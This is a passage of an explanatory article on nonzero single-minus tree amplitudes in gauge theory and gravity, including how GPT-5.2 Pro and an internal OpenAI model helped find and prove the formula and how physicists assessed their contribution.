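The theory known as $\mathcal N=4$ super Yang–Mills has the most supersymmetry possible without gravity. A superamplitude combines the amplitudes for all its particles in one expression, with four anticommuting variables $\eta_i$ for each particle. Brandhuber and colleagues find the single-minus superamplitude for every $n$:

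$$\mathcal A_n=i^{2-n}\,\tilde A_{1\cdots n}\;\Delta\;\delta^2\Big(\sum_i\langle ri\rangle\tilde\lambda_i\Big)\,\delta^4\Big(\sum_i\langle ri\rangle\eta_i\Big),\qquad
\Delta=\frac{\prod_{a=1}^{n-1}\delta(\langle a,a+1\rangle)}{|\langle r1\rangle\langle rn\rangle|}.$$

Here $\tilde A_{1\cdots n}$ is the stripped amplitude without the leftover sign mentioned earlier. The term with all four $\eta$ variables of particle $k$ is the gluon amplitude in which $k$ has negative helicity. Other terms give amplitudes with gluinos and scalars.

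Brandhuber and colleagues took the gluon amplitude from the preprint and showed that only one supersymmetric expression contains it. For $n=3$, this expression reduces to the three-particle superamplitude that physicists already used in recursion relations, which confirms the normalisation and signs. For larger $n$, the superamplitude is only as reliable as the gluon amplitude, because they did not compute it from supersymmetric Feynman diagrams.

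Their main interest was a hidden symmetry. The momenta, drawn end to end, form a closed polygon in spacetime, and dual conformal symmetry acts on the polygon's corners as ordinary conformal symmetry acts on positions. Its supersymmetric extension is called dual superconformal symmetry. Together with ordinary superconformal symmetry, this extension generates an infinite-dimensional algebra called the Yangian, which theorists connect with the conjecture that the theory is exactly solvable when the number of colours is large.

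The standard proof that tree amplitudes have this symmetry uses BCFW recursion, which misses terms with delta functions. The new amplitudes could therefore have broken it. To test this, Brandhuber and colleagues applied an inversion, which replaces each corner $x_i$ by $x_i/x_i^2$. A superamplitude with the symmetry must then be multiplied by $x_1^2x_2^2\cdots x_n^2$. The parts other than the stripped amplitude contribute the following factors:

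| Part of the superamplitude | Factor under inversion |
|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | $(x_1^2)^2\,x_2^2\cdots x_n^2$ |
| Delta function for momentum | $(x_1^2)^3$ |
| Delta function for supermomentum | $(x_1^2)^{-4}$ |

The powers of $x_1^2$ add up to $2+3-4=1$, so these parts already give the required factor, and the stripped amplitude must not change under inversion. Each sign in it is the sign of a bracket that depends on three corners $A$, $B$ and $C$. Inversion divides this bracket by $x_A^2x_B^2x_C^2$, so no sign changes if all the $x_i^2$ are positive.

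One can always arrange this by moving the polygon relative to the origin, because the stripped amplitude depends only on differences between corners. The restriction is necessary because, with mixed signs, inversion can reverse the sign of a propagator's denominator and so change its $i\epsilon$ prescription. The four-gluon amplitude would then not be invariant. With this restriction, the proof covers every $n$. Brandhuber and colleagues expect the full Yangian symmetry to hold too, but have not checked all its generators.

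The paper also tests the Grassmannian integral, a formula that produces this theory's tree amplitudes by integrating over planes in $n$-dimensional space. For single-minus amplitudes the planes are lines, each given by numbers $(c_1,\ldots,c_n)$ up to an overall factor. The integral forces $\lambda_i=c_i\lambda$, which is the half-collinear condition. It reproduces all the delta functions and the helicity factor, but not the stripped amplitude, because it contains no sign functions.

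Brandhuber and colleagues suspect that a more careful choice of real integration region would supply the missing integer. They propose that the chambers are regions in the space of the $c_i$, with walls where some $c_i$ or a sum of them vanishes. But the $c_i$ alone cannot determine the chambers, because the four-gluon amplitude still takes the values $1$, $0$ and $-1$, depending on the $\tilde\lambda_i$, when every $c_i$ is normalised to 1. Any integration region that reproduces the integers must therefore also depend on the $\tilde\lambda_i$.

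Brandhuber and colleagues write a similar superamplitude in $\mathcal N=8$ supergravity, the gravitational theory with the most supersymmetry. It combines the same $\Delta$ with the graviton stripped amplitude and uses eight $\eta$ variables per particle. For three and four particles, scaling and permutation symmetry fix the stripped amplitude up to a constant. They do not know how far this holds for more particles.

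### Other self-dual theories

The change from signs to absolute values suggested to Brandhuber and colleagues that gravity is a "double copy", a theory whose amplitudes one can build from two sets of gauge-theory factors. They could not identify the two copies. Serrani and Skvortsov give a construction of a related kind. They write a self-dual amplitude as a sum over colour orders, in which each gluon amplitude multiplies a product of structure constants, the numbers that define the colour algebra. Replacing the colour algebra with another algebra, which may depend on the momenta, gives the amplitudes of another self-dual theory. For four gravitons the result is, up to normalisation,

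$$M_{1234}=[12][34]\,A_{1234}+[13][24]\,A_{1324}.$$

In the numerical example this is $8\times1+3\times0=8$. The formula agrees with that of Guevara and colleagues for all half-collinear momenta. The new algebra need not define a theory by itself, so this is not a double copy in the usual sense.

The same construction gives nonzero tree amplitudes in all known self-dual theories, including infinitely many with massless particles of spin greater than 2. This matters most for chiral higher-spin gravity, which contains massless particles of every spin. Researchers had hoped that its large symmetry would remove the infinities of quantum gravity, but in flat spacetime the theory seemed to have no scattering. Serrani and Skvortsov claim that the amplitudes are nonzero for complex momenta as well as in Klein space. The claim about complex momenta is open to the same doubt as the one for gluons.

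### Holography

Some of the wider hopes for the result concern celestial holography, a programme to describe scattering in flat spacetime using a theory with two fewer dimensions. Self-dual theories are natural test cases because they have so much symmetry. But, as Miller points out, their tree amplitudes were thought to be zero, so the lower-dimensional theory had nothing to reproduce at the classical level until the half-collinear amplitudes were found.

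Dmitry Ponomarev had suggested that chiral higher-spin gravity in flat spacetime is equivalent to a simple lower-dimensional model, whose correlators also exist only for collinear configurations. Serrani and Skvortsov regard the nonzero amplitudes as the missing ingredient in this proposal, but say that someone still has to show that the amplitudes equal those correlators. Guevara and colleagues announced in their gluon preprint that, in some cases, the amplitudes become Lauricella functions (a generalisation of hypergeometric functions) in the variables of celestial holography, but left the details for a later publication.

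Anti-de Sitter space offers another way to study self-dual theories, because its boundary makes their correlators nonzero without special momenta. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* defines the theory as a limit of ordinary Yang–Mills theory that suppresses fluctuations of the wrong duality. The limit uses the θ term, an addition to the Yang–Mills action that affects Feynman diagrams when there is a boundary but not in flat space. Tree correlators with fewer than two plus gluons then vanish, and those with exactly two have a closed formula for any total number of gluons.

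The flat-spacetime limit places the half-collinear amplitudes within a theory that has ordinary, nonzero correlators. The paper checks this limit for three and four gluons. The longer-term goal is to construct a three-dimensional boundary theory equivalent to self-dual Yang–Mills theory in the interior, but nobody has done so yet.

### One-loop amplitudes

The new terms might seem to undermine established one-loop results. Miller's argument that all-plus one-loop amplitudes are rational, described earlier, relies on single-minus trees vanishing. He also relies on this to discard a possible loop correction to the tree-level behaviour when two external gluons become parallel. He does not discuss the half-collinear exception in either argument.

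Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the new tree amplitudes "leave an imprint on the known rational one-loop amplitudes", and call this a natural first question. They connect it with William Bardeen's conjecture that the all-plus loop amplitudes come from an anomaly, in which quantum effects break a symmetry of the classical self-dual theory. Neither they nor Miller calculate any effect of the new tree amplitudes on the loop amplitudes, and the papers on gravitons, higher spins and anti-de Sitter space contain no such calculation.

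The argument for rationality involves cutting the loop into two tree amplitudes that share two internal gluons. If both are single-minus, each is nonzero only when all its gluons have proportional $\lambda$ spinors. Because the two amplitudes share the internal gluons, their product is nonzero only when all the external gluons have proportional spinors too. So even in Klein space, this kind of cut can contribute to an all-plus amplitude only if the external momenta are half-collinear, and the usual argument holds for other momenta.

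Single-minus trees can contribute to one-loop single-minus amplitudes even when the external momenta are not all half-collinear. Cutting the loop can give a single-minus tree on one side and an MHV tree on the other. The MHV tree does not need half-collinear momenta, so only the external gluons on the single-minus side must have proportional $\lambda$ spinors. With two external gluons on that side, the only condition on the external momenta is that one angle bracket vanishes.

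## How was the result found, and what did AI contribute?

Physicists discovered that single-minus tree amplitudes need not vanish, and AI models found and proved the simple formula for them in the decay region. Guevara had calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. GPT‑5.2 Pro, a publicly sold OpenAI model, simplified his results and guessed the formula for any number of gluons. A second, unreleased OpenAI model derived the same formula and proved it.

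| Step | Who did it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole in the textbook argument | Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger | About a year before the preprint |
| Amplitudes for up to six gluons | Mainly Guevara | Before the AI work of early 2026 |
| Decay region, simplified expressions and general formula | GPT‑5.2 Pro, in conversation with the authors | Early 2026 |
| Proof of the formula | Internal OpenAI model | Early 2026 |
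| Checks and write-up | The authors | About a week before the preprint of 12 February 2026 |

The preprint has only one short paragraph on AI, so most of the detail comes from later accounts. OpenAI summarized AI's contribution in its 13 February announcement. Strominger and Alexandru Lupsasca spoke to the Harvard Gazette, the university's news service, for *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* Lupsasca also gave a much longer interview to the podcast Latent Space, *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), which was released in May but dates from about mid-March. All these accounts come from OpenAI or from people who wrote the preprint, two of whom, Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, work at OpenAI. OpenAI released no transcript of the gluon conversations, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the models had.

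### A year without a simple formula

About a year before the preprint, Guevara, Skinner and Strominger understood that the standard argument has an exception. They calculated the amplitudes, but the expressions grew to 32 terms at six gluons. Because the Parke–Taylor formula is short, they expected the single-minus amplitudes to have a short formula too, and spent the year looking for it. Lupsasca calls Guevara the "unsung hero" of the story for the calculations he did by hand.

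They also tried AI early on. In spring 2025 they gave Guevara's result to ChatGPT, and according to Strominger, "It just fumbled."

Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, had meanwhile changed his mind about AI. In June 2025 he published a paper on new symmetries of black holes. When GPT‑5 came out that August, he asked the Pro version to find them, and it answered that there were none. He then gave it an easier version of the problem, set in empty space, which it solved. When he tried the black-hole problem again, it found the symmetries. These last two steps together took less than 30 minutes. In October he joined OpenAI as the first hire of its new science programme.

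Lupsasca planned to invite a different physicist every month until the models solved one of the physicists' problems. Strominger, the first, chose the gluon problem because it was still unsolved after a sustained effort but understood well enough to state clearly. Neither expected a breakthrough.

That choice made the task easier for a model. The recursion already determined the answer for every number of gluons, so the team could test any proposed formula. They did not know whether a short form existed, and Lupsasca points out that nobody can know in advance whether an expression will simplify.

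### From 32 terms to a proof

The work with GPT‑5.2 Pro began the week before Strominger's visit and spanned many separate conversations. The physicists first gave the model the five-gluon amplitude, a sum of eight terms, and asked whether it could simplify the sum. In the interview, Lupsasca recalls the model answering that the sum becomes a short product in a special region. At some point the model reported that it had written Python code and tried about 5,000 possibilities.

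They then gave the model the six-gluon amplitude, which simplified in the same way. Nobody had written out the amplitude for seven gluons. They next asked for a formula for any number of gluons, and the model proposed the one in the preprint. Each reply took about 20 minutes.

GPT‑5.2 Pro could not prove its formula, so the team turned to the internal model, which Strominger nicknamed "Super Chat". Lupsasca says they told this model which region to consider but withheld the formula. After about 12 hours, it returned the same formula with a proof. He says the proof in the preprint is basically what the model produced.

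The proof in the preprint is an ordinary written argument, not code for a proof checker, though OpenAI calls it a "formal proof". The authors checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion. They also tested it against the soft theorem and the relations between colour orders. The Harvard Gazette reports that the group spent a week checking the calculations and writing the paper.

Lupsasca regards the second model's agreement as extra confirmation. How much it adds depends on how different the two models were, because two versions of one model could make the same reasoning error. The sources describe the second model differently. Guevara and colleagues call it "a new internal OpenAI model", while OpenAI's announcement describes a scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2, meaning the same model with added software that lets it work for longer. The proof and the hand checks are much stronger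 evidence that the formula is right.

### Who found the decay region?

The accounts are least clear about who proposed the decay region. The preprint introduces it without crediting anyone. OpenAI's announcement credits GPT‑5.2 Pro with the simplified expressions, which hold only in that region, but does not say how anyone arrived at it. Lupsasca says in the interview that the model found it, but adds that "there was a lot of exchange" and that the process was very experimental, so hints from the physicists may have helped.

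The answer affects how much credit the model deserves. The general formula is not hard to guess from the product formulas for three to six gluons, because each additional gluon adds one factor of the same kind. One of the podcast's hosts said that most beginning graduate students would see it. Finding a region in which eight terms reduce to a product is harder, because nothing in the eight-term formula points to it. The February announcement did not mention this step, but if Lupsasca's recollection is accurate, it was GPT‑5.2 Pro's most original contribution.

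The accounts also differ on when the models solved the problem. Lupsasca says that ChatGPT had solved it before Strominger got off the plane. The Harvard Gazette says Strominger visited OpenAI to pose the problem to the internal model, and in the preprint he thanks OpenAI for its hospitality "where this project was completed". These statements are compatible if GPT‑5.2 Pro found the formula before the visit and the rest of the work was completed during it, but no account gives the date of the 12-hour run.

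The physicists supplied the loophole, the recursion and the examples, and the formula covers only part of the half-collinear regime. The Harvard Gazette therefore overstates what the internal model did when it reports that the model solved the problem "in its entirety".

### A common error in the coverage

Lupsasca says the understanding that the amplitude is not zero "came from the humans like a year ago". Some reports instead credit the AI with this discovery. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery*, for example, states that GPT‑5.2 identified the half-collinear regime as an exception to the textbook argument.

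The confusion probably comes from mixing up two regions. The show notes for Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* also credit the model with finding the half-collinear regime, but a footnote describes this as one particle decaying into $n-1$ others. That is the decay region, a smaller set of momenta inside the half-collinear regime. The physicists found the half-collinear regime, where the amplitude can be nonzero, and the model apparently found the decay region, where the amplitude's formula is short.

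### What other physicists made of it

OpenAI published comments from two physicists with its announcement. Arkani-Hamed, who had encountered these momenta years earlier, wrote that finding simple formulas had always struck him as "fiddly" and possibly something computers could automate. He thought this example especially well suited to current AI tools and hoped for a general-purpose tool that recognises simple formulas. He praised the model's skill at finding such formulas, which has long been important in amplitudes research, but did not suggest that it understood why the amplitudes matter.

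Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the preprint "journal-level research" and said that dialogue between physicists and language models can generate fundamentally new knowledge. He also saw the work as a template for validating what a model proposes, because experts had checked the output. Craig said this in February, but he is no longer an outside judge of OpenAI's models. He later became a visiting scientist at the company, and in its *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, from November 2026, he describes using GPT‑6 Astra in his own research.

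Anthropic, a competitor, gave a more reserved assessment in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026). The paper agrees that the model contributed something the physicists had not found, but describes this as pattern recognition in structured formulas, which is different from knowing where to look. It also argues that the nonzero amplitude would have been interesting even without the short formula. This assessment is fair about the half-collinear regime, but it does not consider the decay region, where the model did work out where to look, according to Lupsasca's later account.

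Jakub Krys wrote the most detailed outside assessment, *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, about a month after the announcement. He had finished a PhD on scattering amplitudes two years earlier and had used the vanishing of the single-minus amplitude in his own calculations. He says he never had a reason to question it.

Krys divides the preprint into three parts. He credits the physicists alone with finding the loophole, and considers this the hardest kind of step because it meant doubting a statement in advanced textbooks. He calls the simplification and the conjecture joint work. Software such as Mathematica can manipulate such expressions, he says, but only if the user already knows which steps to apply and in what order. He puts the model's work here at the level of a PhD student.

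He attributes the proof, which impressed him most, to AI, but with a question mark because he could not see the conversation. He put his chance of producing it without strong assistance at under 5% and thought it would probably take a team of experienced researchers. He also admits he did not fully follow one step, the proof that the vertex factor $V$ vanishes for outgoing gluons. Once one knows what to show, that step has a short proof, the argument about averages in an earlier section. His estimate is about finding the proof, which is much harder than checking it.

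Strominger was unsure how much time the models had saved. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he told the Harvard Gazette, but he said he and his collaborators might also never have found it.

### Could a model have found the loophole?

Krys also tested whether a model could repeat the physicists' first step. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning turned on and web search off, so that it could not look up the preprint. He wrote three prompts and ran each three or four times.

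All three prompts began with the same background: single-minus tree amplitudes for gluons are known to vanish, and the standard proof counts how polarisation vectors pair with momenta. They then differed in how much they revealed:

- The first prompt asked whether the argument always holds or has exceptions.
- The second told the model that someone had recently discovered a flaw in the argument, and asked it to find the flaw.
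- The third told the model that the argument is incorrect "in a specific kinematic regime". It asked for the exact configuration of momenta and for the signature of the spacetime, meaning its numbers of time and space dimensions, with Minkowski space as an example of the format.

With the first prompt, the model identified diagrams with loops as a case where the amplitudes are nonzero, and reproduced other proofs that they vanish at tree level. It did not examine special momenta. With the second prompt, it reasoned for longer and examined many more possibilities, but did not find the flaw. With the third, it quickly identified the half-collinear regime in every run, by the same reasoning as in the preprint. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also found the flaw.

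Krys thought that even with the third prompt his own chance of success would have been below 50%. But the hint revealed that the exception involves special momenta, and the request for a signature suggested that the exception might lie outside ordinary spacetime. The physicists had to come up with both ideas themselves, without being told that an exception existed.

The test also covers only the first part of the discovery, because Krys did not ask Claude to show that the amplitude is nonzero. His account did not allow him to share the conversations.

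Lupsasca said in the interview that he had not tried a comparable experiment with a model trained before the preprint. He had given ChatGPT the finished gluon paper and asked what to study next, and its top three suggestions matched his own. He still thinks choosing the right question is the skill the models mostly lack, and compares them to a technically brilliant graduate student who needs a precisely stated problem.

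### AI in the follow-up papers

The graviton paper is better documented. According to OpenAI's post *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*, the researchers used GPT‑5.2 Pro, and the post links to a 110-page transcript of one of the conversations. Krys worked out from a time code in the transcript's web address that the conversation began on 17 February 2026. The paper appeared on 4 March.

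The physicists gave the model the full text of the gluon paper, told it to study the appendices closely, and asked it to generalise the paper to gravity. They also pointed out two ways in which gravity differs. Krys lists eleven further prompts, several of which are only instructions to carry on. Near the end, the physicists asked the model to write the whole paper and to mark in red any step it was unsure of.

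The physicists gave the model more direction in two of the prompts. In one, they told it to use the matrix-tree theorem, which turns a sum over trees into a determinant. Lupsasca calls the theorem a crucial ingredient and says Guevara and Skinner were surprised when the AI applied it. The list of prompts alone does not show who mentioned the theorem first. In the other prompt, they asked whether extra conditions would simplify the vertex factor further, and suggested a particular ordering of the $\tilde z$ values as an example. The model responded with the region that has a single outlier, where the graviton amplitude becomes a product. Krys credits the AI with this region. The model found the exact condition, but the physicists had told it what kind of condition to look for.

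The transcript does not cover all the work on gravitons. On 13 February, four days before this conversation began, OpenAI announced that GPT‑5.2 had already helped extend the amplitudes to gravitons. Lupsasca also mentions a separate, unreleased conversation about the infinite-dimensional symmetry. The physicists led the model through that topic. Strominger wrote the abstract and introduction. Lupsasca says the paper is very close to the model's draft from the third section on.

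He says that the team could have released the second paper three days after the first but spent most of the next three weeks checking it and writing it up. AI's clearest effect on this work was to shift the team's time from calculating to checking. That shift depended on the gluon paper, because the new calculation could reuse its structure even though the mathematics was different.

Other researchers on the topic also relied on AI. Brandhuber and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the calculations for their paper on supersymmetric amplitudes, under their supervision. People sometimes did more than pose a question for a model to answer. For the general formula in *Gluons and Knots*, a model suggested the form of the answer and Guevara repaired it.

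### Publication status

The gluon paper has been public as a preprint since February. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the paper was "being submitted for publication", and the page still had that wording in November 2026, with no journal named. Serrani and Skvortsov's calculation and the computer-checked proof of the general formula also support the result, so journal review matters less than it would if the paper were the only evidence.
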